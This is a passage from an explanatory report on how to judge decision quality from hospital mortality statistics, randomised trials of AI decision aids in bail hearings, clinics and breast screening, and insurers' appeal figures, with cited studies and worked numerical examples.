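A hospital's death rate averages out luck but not differences in how sick its patients were, and hospitals, unlike the radiologists, do not receive patients at random. Statisticians therefore use age, diagnosis and other recorded conditions to estimate each patient's risk of death, then add up the risks to get the expected number of deaths. In this invented example, 10% of high-risk patients and 2% of low-risk patients die nationally.

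| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 600 | 200 |
| Low-risk patients | 400 | 800 |
| Expected deaths | 68 | 36 |
| Actual deaths | 60 | 40 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.88 | 1.11 |

Hospital A has more deaths but does better than expected, while Hospital B does worse than expected. But the adjustment depends on what staff record. If Hospital B recorded 100 of its low-risk patients as high-risk, its expected deaths would rise to 44 and its ratio would fall to 0.91. It would look better than average with the same 40 deaths.

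Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that hospitals recorded several risk factors much more often after New York State began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. They attributed 41% of the fall in the risk-adjusted death rate to this change. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published such figures, with patients in other states. They found that surgeons in the two states shifted their operations towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes.

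Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has cut payments since 2012 to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. Readmission rates fell, but Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) traced about half of the apparent improvement to a change in billing forms that allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses for each patient. A patient who dies at home cannot be readmitted, so a hospital that sends people home too early could also lower its readmission rate if enough of them die.

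Death rates are also unreliable when a hospital treats few patients. Suppose an operation kills 3% of patients nationally and a hospital performs it 50 times a year. Even if the hospital's risk is exactly average, it has a 19% chance of three or more deaths, a rate of at least 6%. A hospital with twice the average risk has a 19% chance of at most one death, which would make it look better than average. Medicare's statistical models pull the estimates for small hospitals towards the national average, which reduces false alarms but also makes a dangerous small hospital harder to find.

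Even a precise, well-adjusted death rate may be a poor measure of the quality of decisions. For *Avoidability of Hospital Deaths and Association with Hospital-Wide Mortality Ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), doctors reviewed 100 deaths from each of 34 English hospital trusts. They judged 3.6% of the deaths avoidable, and a trust's share of avoidable deaths was only weakly related to its adjusted death rate. If 3.6% of a hospital's deaths were avoidable, preventing all of them would lower a death rate of 5% to about 4.8%.

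### Forecasts that bring about their own confirmation

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors and families then decide whether to continue life support, based partly on a forecast of whether the patient will wake up. If they withdraw support, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the forecast even if it was wrong. This problem is easier to overlook than the visible gap in a jailed defendant's records, because these patients have a recorded outcome.

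Suppose 100 comatose patients lack a certain reflex. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, who all die, and continue to treat 20, of whom 2 wake up and 18 die. The records show a death rate of 98%. If the 80 had the same chance of waking up with treatment as the 20, treating everyone would have saved about 8 more patients, and the death rate would have been 90%. A program that learned from the records would forecast a 2% chance of recovery. If doctors trusted it and withdrew support from 95 of the next 100 such patients, the expected death rate would rise to 99.5%, and the program would seem more accurate.

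*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in which case doctors may also have limited treatment. With full treatment, the recovery rate would have been between 26%, if none of these 1,431 patients could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

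Elmer's team recruited 38 international experts to narrow this range. Groups of three or four discussed each case by video, then each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued. In 36% of cases every expert put the chance below 1%, and in 16% every expert put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

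At least one expert therefore put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 64% of the deaths, but in 86% of cases every expert put it below 10%. If these upper limits are correct and everyone in the other 14% would have recovered, the overall recovery rate would have been at most about 37%. The experts' opinions narrow the gap between the bounds from 60 percentage points to 11.

Those opinions may be unreliable. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts who worked at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did. All the experts had learned from a medical literature in which the death rates already reflected withdrawal of treatment.

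In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (August 2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues used the same expert estimates to test prediction programs. Their data covered 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome. They trained some programs only on patients with known outcomes and others partly on the experts' estimates.

| Training of the program | Ranking score, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
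|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a program gives a patient who recovered a higher forecast than one who did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting recovery as 1 and a poor outcome as 0, so lower is better. The three programs have nearly identical ranking scores, but their forecasts differ. The program trained only on known outcomes gave patients without known outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did, probably because 68% of the patients it had learned from had recovered. The program that relied heavily on the experts gave low chances to nearly everyone, including patients who recovered. Its Brier score was worse than 0.22,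 the score from forecasting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome.

Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as the truth and recommend reporting results for the two groups of patients separately. A hospital that tested such a program only on patients with known outcomes would learn almost nothing about how accurate its forecasts are for the patients whose treatment is most in question.

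### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program scored patients by their predicted future medical costs instead of their need for care, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

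The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A program that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and comparing only its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the developer changed the program to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

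Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which a recorded label can depart from what decision-makers care about:

- **Measurement error.** The label stands for something else, as cost stood for illness.
- **Intervention effects.** The decision changes the outcome. If a program flags a patient as high-risk and extra care keeps the patient well, the warning will look like a mistake.
- **Selective labels.** Some outcomes are missing, as for jailed defendants.
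- **Selection bias.** Past decision-makers treated some groups differently, so the records contain too many or too few of their outcomes.
- **Confounding.** Something outside the records, such as how ill a patient looked at the bedside, affected both the decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can affect any label, but the other problems arise only when the decision can influence the outcome. Withdrawing life support, for example, determines the recorded outcome, whereas checking an X-ray for a fracture doesn't change whether the bone is broken.

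Evaluators can find such problems with the "Oracle Test", which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research on child welfare. The evaluator imagines a program that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. For example, a perfect predictor of cost would still underrate Black patients' needs, and a perfect predictor of death after cardiac arrest would partly be predicting when doctors stop treatment. Evaluators can also check a program against several labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared a program's scores with patients' chronic illnesses as well as their costs.

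Researchers who study people working with AI seldom take these problems into account. In 66 of the 72 experiments that Guerdan and colleagues examined, researchers treated the recorded label as the real goal, gave the person and the program the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 experiments varied how much the decision changed the outcome.

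## Randomised trials of AI assistance

A randomised trial of AI assistance assigns AI advice to cases at random, so the cases with and without it are alike on average. Researchers who ran such a trial in a Wisconsin court also found a way around the selective labels problem.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a defendant's first hearing can order a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that uses age and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

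The trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's output at each hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They had the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

A signature bond counts as a mistake if the defendant goes on to commit a new crime, and cash bail counts as a mistake if the defendant would not have committed one on a signature bond. Court records show how many signature bonds were mistakes, but not how many cash bail orders were, because they don't show what those defendants would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). Nobody can therefore calculate the judges' error rate, whether or not the judges have the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

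### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

G is the share of defendants who would not commit a new crime on a signature bond. Some of them receive a signature bond, and the court can count them because they commit no new crime. T is their share of all defendants. The rest receive cash bail they did not need, and B is their share of all defendants. So G = T + B.

Because chance decided which hearings came with the PSA, G is the same in both groups apart from sampling error. With 1 for hearings with the PSA and 0 for hearings without it,

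T₁ + B₁ = T₀ + B₀, so B₁ − B₀ = T₀ − T₁

Nobody can observe B₁ or B₀, but T₁ and T₀ are in the court's records. If harmless releases become rarer, needless bail must have become more common by the same amount. Let C be the share of defendants who commit a new crime after a signature bond, which is also on record. The change in the error rate is then

(C₁ + B₁) − (C₀ + B₀) = (C₁ − C₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

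An example with invented numbers shows how much this achieves.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 190 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 540 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |
| Possible number of mistakes | 190 to 440 | 160 to 460 |

The two ranges overlap almost entirely, but per 1,000 defendants, judges with the PSA made 10 fewer mistakes, whatever the true totals are. They released 30 fewer people who offended and 20 fewer who did not, so they must have set bail needlessly for 20 more people. The same method can compare a strict and a lenient judge with randomly assigned cases, but here it compares the same judges with and without the advice.

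The method lets judges use anything they notice in the courtroom, recorded or not. It assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if a judge warned a defendant about a high score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour. The method also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. A judge who applied lessons from the PSA at hearings without it would make the measured benefit smaller. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more credible.

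### More agreement, no fewer mistakes

The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* contains the counts for each combination of decision and recommendation.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, PSA recommended signature bond | 89 | 70 |
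| All cash bail orders | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, 5.6 percentage points more often than judges who didn't see it. A court that gave the PSA to everyone and reported only the 75.5% would greatly exaggerate its influence, because judges agreed about 70% of the time without seeing it. The share of defendants who had to pay bail hardly changed, so the PSA seems to have affected who had to pay more than how many.

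The judges' error rate did not measurably improve. With only two options, every changed decision either corrects a mistake or creates one, so if the PSA changed decisions without changing the error rate, it led judges to make about as many new mistakes as they avoided.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the paper's supporting information gives a standard error of 3.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about seven points either way. A trial of 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point change in the error rate, and an 80% chance would require about 7,700 cases. The PSA could therefore have prevented a modest number of mistakes without anyone detecting it. The interim data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the full results should be more precise.

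The PSA never decided a case alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put bounds on how it would have done. The comparison depends only on cases where the judge and the PSA differed. Judges working without the PSA released 195 people for whom it recommended bail. If 60 of them committed a new crime, the PSA would have imposed 135 needless bail orders that the judges avoided. These judges also imposed bail on 89 people whom the PSA recommended releasing, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. But even if none of them would have committed a new crime, the PSA would have avoided only 89 needless orders, so it would still have imposed at least 46 more than the judges.

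Results from the actual data were similar, with substantially more needless bail under the PSA alone. In the 2024 version, the PSA alone also made significantly more mistakes overall when the outcome was missed court dates or violent crime. Llama 3, a now-outdated open language model, was also harsher than the judges.

The Dane County result seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that a risk score did better than about 90% of judges in another city. They compared the score with each judge at that judge's own release rate. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges set it for 25%. The PSA may therefore rank defendants well but set the threshold for bail too low.

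### What an override rate can hide

Agencies often monitor how frequently staff depart from AI advice, because they can count it without knowing which decisions were right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why this figure does not measure quality. They separate overrides that correct a wrong recommendation from overrides that reject a right one. By their definitions,

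final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

where each term is a share of all cases. Overriding improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose that an AI system is right in 7 cases out of 10 and that a person overrides it in 3.

| Recommendations that the person overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 100% |
| 2 wrong, 1 right | 80% |
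| 1 wrong, 2 right | 60% |
| 3 right | 40% |

All four people have an override rate of 30%. Someone who overrode the AI in three cases at random would be right 58% of the time on average, which is worse than always following the AI. Pressing staff to override less would help the people in the last two rows and harm those in the first two.

In Dane County, the override rate fell from 30% to 24.5% when judges saw the PSA, and the error rate did not measurably change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no statistically significant evidence that judges overrode the PSA correctly, whether it had recommended cash bail or a signature bond.

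### How bad is each mistake?

As with the strict and lenient judges, whether the PSA helps depends on how bad a needless bail order is compared with a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this ratio ℓ, so the change in total harm is (C₁ − C₀) − ℓ(T₁ − T₀). In the invented example, this is −30 + 20ℓ per 1,000 defendants, so the PSA reduces total harm if ℓ is below 1.5 and increases it if ℓ is above 1.5.

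In the real data, the judges did better than the PSA alone if a needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime (ℓ ≥ 1.78). Below that, the data did not settle the question, and no tested value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 favoured the PSA. Reporting a trial this way is useful because readers who disagree about bail can look up the answer for their own values.

The framework also considers only what a defendant would do on a signature bond. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, and one of them might then commit a crime that they would also have committed on a signature bond. The framework counts that bail order as correct, although it did not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that considering what the defendant would do under both cash bail and a signature bond would generally require stronger assumptions.

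A legal tool can also change how many defendants judges release. The supporting information cites an older randomised trial that gave courts a simple risk tool and defendants phone reminders. The share of defendants released without payment rose from 14% to 60%, with no statistically significant change in missed court dates. Because the trial tested both together, it doesn't show how defendants would have behaved without the reminders.

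### A consultation tool in Nairobi

Medical researchers can follow patients treated with and without AI assistance and ask other doctors to judge the decisions. Two studies of the same tool in Kenya did both, and the two measures gave different impressions.

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat most patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

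*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The trial covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. By their ratings, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

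The doctors' ratings imply that officers without the tool made treatment errors in about 57% of visits. If only about 4% of patients felt no better after eight days, most of those errors had no effect that patients noticed in that time. Patients' behaviour can also make bad treatment look better than it was. Patients who received medicine the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

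The doctors were not very reliable either. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa for treatment errors was 0.22, far below the 0.63 of the malpractice reviewers. In a trial this is less damaging than in an audit. If doctors mark a share q_w of wrong decisions and q_r of right ones, the difference between the two groups in marked errors is

(q_w − q_r)(e₁ − e₀)

where e₁ and e₀ are the true error rates with and without the tool. Poor raters make the difference look smaller but cannot create one, provided they are equally accurate for both groups. This condition is doubtful here. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and the doctors saw only the notes. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where a fuller note is most likely to look like better care.

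Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the larger reduction could be because a language model had already prompted the officers to improve their notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to prefer the doctors' figures.

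### A second trial in the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a near-identical version of AI Consult, with patient outcomes as the main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then judged which patients had treatment failure within 14 days.

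Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which shows that some 200 failures provide little evidence. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

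An expert panel nevertheless gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers with the tool. For example, the odds that the panel judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The ratings alone suggest that the tool clearly improved care, but the outcomes show no proven effect. The tool probably did improve decisions somewhat, since blinded raters or expert reviewers found this in both studies, but nobody has shown that patients became healthier as a result.

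The second trial also shows that agreement is hard to interpret. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, a combined rate of 77% that an agency might report as a success. However, the experts thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

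### Breast cancers found between screenings

A woman whose mammogram looks clear does not normally have a biopsy, so a screening programme cannot immediately count the cancers that its radiologists miss. Swedish researchers faced this problem in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in a public screening programme. In the AI group, a program called Transpara sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's findings as support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every image.

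The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The higher detection rate is not necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an early safety analysis of 80,033 women found the same false alarm rate, 1.5%, in both groups.

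The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. As with bail, randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers that would cause symptoms before the next screening if screening missed them. If one group has fewer interval cancers, its radiologists must have caught more of these.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. The trial is therefore strong evidence that radiologists using AI can read far fewer images without missing more cancers, but only suggestive evidence that they miss fewer.

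Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening finds, rose significantly, by 6.7 points. But sensitivity can rise even if the number of missed cancers stays the same. For example, if radiologists find 50 cancers and another 20 appear later, sensitivity is 71%. If they also find 10 cancers that would never have caused harm, sensitivity rises to 75%, although 20 still appear later.

Only some interval cancers result from a radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at 119 earlier mammograms from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden, catching every visible sign would reduce interval cancers by only about a third, so a fall of 12% would be quite large.

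### Clinicians who saw wrong advice

A live trial averages the effects of an AI system's good and bad advice. Experimenters can measure them separately by using past cases with known diagnoses. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) did this with 259 American clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Several doctors had reviewed the records to establish whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it.

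For conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time working alone and 50% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction. With the prediction, they gave more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones. Their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 among doctors, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

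Jabbour and colleagues then tested a common remedy, in which the AI withholds a doubtful prediction and displays a message that it defers to the clinician. Accuracy recovered only to 55%. Unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Developers who simulate such a system usually assume that when the AI defers, clinicians will act as they would without it, and this result is good evidence against that assumption.

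The participants answered an online survey and knew that no patient was at risk, so the effect in a hospital could be smaller or larger. AI assistance could also cause this kind of harm and still improve accuracy overall. If an AI is wrong about 10% of conditions and lowers clinicians' accuracy on them by 12 points, a gain of about 1.3 points on the other 90% is enough to offset the loss.

### Rare harms, changing use and people outside the trial

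Serious harms are rare in primary care, so even large trials record few of them. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 6 deaths and 27 hospital admissions, none of which independent reviewers attributed to the tool. They report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and told Michigan Public (2026) that without the AI tool the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case hardly changes a 2% failure rate, however much it matters to the family.

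The effect of a tool also depends on how people use it, which can change quickly. In the first month of the 2025 Penda study, officers with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference compatible with no effect. They left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as officers without the tool would have. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. But towards the end, the officers who ignored the most alerts began to ignore more of them again. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their trial may have measured its effect under weaker encouragement.

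The software also changes between versions, and MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. A programme that used the newer version with MASAI's rules would send images from a different set of women to a second radiologist.

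Finally, a trial includes only people who reach the point of decision. The Dane County trial began at the bail hearing, so it could not show whether police or prosecutors would treat people differently if they knew that the judge would see a score. The 2026 Penda trial left out patients who needed emergency care and those whom researchers could not contact afterwards. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, although the later trial found no gap. If every visit in a full clinic took that much longer, its clinicians would see about a fifth fewer patients a day, and patients who gave up waiting would not appear in either group's error rate.

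## Appeal statistics of health insurers and online platforms

Outsiders judging the decisions of a health insurer or an online platform usually have to rely on the appeal statistics that regulators require these companies to publish, because they seldom have a randomised trial to consult. For one large American programme, federal inspectors have also audited a random sample of the same kind of decision, so we can compare the audit with the appeal statistics.

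### Medicare Advantage denials in 2024

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare's benefits for a fixed payment per patient, so they save money whenever they refuse a service. They can require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. A patient or doctor who disagrees with a denial appeals first to the insurer itself.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers must send to the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests (7.7%). A partial denial might allow 10 of 14 therapy sessions, for example. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

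Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9.3% of all denials, and upheld about 90,000. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million, so the 80.7% overturn rate on appeal does not establish that insurers wrongly refused 3.3 million requests. If the insurers' reviewers were right about every appeal, the bounds derived earlier put the share of wrong denials between 9.3% and 97.8%. Assuming that people are at least as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one lowers the upper limit only to 80.7%. As with disability claims, appeals provide no evidence about requests that insurers wrongly approved.

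### A random sample from June 2019

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a random audit of prior-authorisation denials. It was published by the Office of Inspector General, which inspects the programmes of the US Department of Health and Human Services, including Medicare. The office listed every prior-authorisation denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and randomly selected 250, of which 247 qualified for review.

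Experts in medical billing checked the denied requests against Medicare's coverage rules, and a doctor read the file if the case depended on medical need. The inspectors counted a service as medically necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed that it was. They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests had met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

Within three months, insurers had approved only about a fifth of the denied requests that met the rules (2.8% of all denials, out of 13.3%). Most of the denials that the inspectors considered wrong stood because nobody challenged them. Whenever a patient or doctor appealed one of these in the sample, the insurer reversed it.

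KFF reports that in 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. At an 80% reversal rate, 1,000 denials would lead to 75 appeals and 60 reversals.

| Per 1,000 denials in 2019 | Overturned | Upheld on appeal | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request met Medicare's rules | 28 | 0 | 105 | 133 |
| Request did not meet them | 32 | 15 | 820 | 867 |
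| Total | 60 | 15 | 925 | 1,000 |

On these figures, people appealed about 21% of the wrong denials and 5% of the right ones, so wrong denials were about four times as likely to be appealed. But insurers also overturned 32 of the 47 appealed denials that the inspectors would have accepted. This seems to violate the assumption behind the bounds that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

The estimate that 28 of the 60 reversals corrected errors is very uncertain. The two sources cover different insurers and periods, and the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, so the number could be anywhere from 14 to 57. The inspectors' estimate that insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials does not depend on KFF's figures.

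### Why the audit and the appeals disagree

An insurer may overturn a correct denial because it has received new documents. Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the patient's notes. The insurer denies the request, the doctor appeals with the notes, and the insurer approves it. Each decision was right given the documents the insurer had at the time. KFF acknowledges that missing documents could partly explain high reversal rates.

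A denial may have been wrong even if the insurer reversed it only after receiving new documents. An insurer refused a CT scan to a woman with cancer of the womb, then approved it five weeks later after her doctor appealed and sent more information. The inspectors' doctors decided that the original request had already contained enough information to approve it. An evaluator who has only the appeal record can't tell this case from one in which the doctor forgot to send necessary information.

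The inspectors and the insurers also applied different standards. Many of the denials that the inspectors criticised followed the insurer's own criteria, which were more detailed than Medicare's. One insurer refused an MRI to a 69-year-old with a weak and painful hand because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Another refused a walking frame to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare officials told the inspectors that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules. The inspectors therefore could not tell whether all these denials were improper, and the share of forbidden denials may have been below 13%. A stricter rule, which covers plans from 2024 onwards, forbids prior-authorisation requirements that make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare, the version that the government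 runs itself.

The inspectors' procedure may also have missed errors. One doctor could clear a denial by finding the service unnecessary, but three had to agree that the patient needed it. The files came from the insurers, and the inspectors could not check whether they were complete.

The choice to appeal can distort the figures even within one programme. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few kinds of service, and KFF reports the 2022 results for each one separately. The last column is the product of the two rates.

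| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The equipment denials had by far the highest reversal rate on appeal, but reviewers overturned a larger share of all ambulance denials, because people appealed those 13 times as often. Perhaps ambulance companies, which make the same trip repeatedly for the same patient, have enough at stake to appeal weak cases, while few people appeal over a piece of equipment unless they are sure to win. The ambulance decisions could also be worse, and the appeal figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

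### Three markets, three reversal rates

A 2024 federal regulation requires insurers in several markets to post prior authorisation figures on their websites each year. The insurers published the first figures, for 2025, in 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles those from the largest ones. Besides Medicare Advantage, the figures cover Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers serve people with low incomes, and the federal Marketplace, where individuals buy their own insurance.

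| Market | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest insurer | Highest insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Kaiser Permanente, 40% | Centene, over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | CVS, 22% | UnitedHealth Group, 81% |
| Federal Marketplace | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation, 16% | Centene, 54% |

Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the Marketplace. The two markets have different appeal procedures, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that Centene's staff make far worse first decisions about older patients.

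If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The HHS inspector general has suggested that automatic review may encourage insurers to look harder at their denials on the first appeal. Suppose an insurer receives 100 appeals, of which 45 concern clear mistakes and 25 are doubtful. Without outside review, it might overturn only the 45. With outside review, it might also overturn the doubtful ones, which would raise its reversal rate from 45% to 70% even though its original decisions were equally good.

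This explanation fits the gap between the markets, but nobody has tested it, and Medicare Advantage patients are also older and need different treatments. Automatic review cannot explain the differences among Medicare Advantage insurers, since all of them are subject to it. Kaiser Permanente, which had the lowest rate, generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so the people who request treatment may know better what it will approve. In 2024, Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of its denials, and 51% of those appeals succeeded. Less than 1% of Kaiser's denials are therefore known to have been reversed, but this low rate is very weak evidence that the rest were right.

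### Percentages without counts

The regulation requires insurers to publish percentages but not the counts used to calculate them. An insurer that reports approving 0% of requests after appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF also left out the appeal figures of one Medicaid insurer, L.A. Care Health Plan, because the plan had not reported reversals as a share of appeals.

Without appeal counts, KFF could not calculate the share of all appeals that succeeded, so it averaged the insurers' percentages, weighted by membership. If two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 90% of 100 appealed denials while the other overturns 40% of 900, the weighted average is 65%. But only 450 of the 1,000 appeals, or 45%, succeeded.

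The Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 80.7% for 2024 was calculated from counts, while the 67% for 2025 is an average that covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests. The fall therefore does not show that insurers became less willing to overturn denials.

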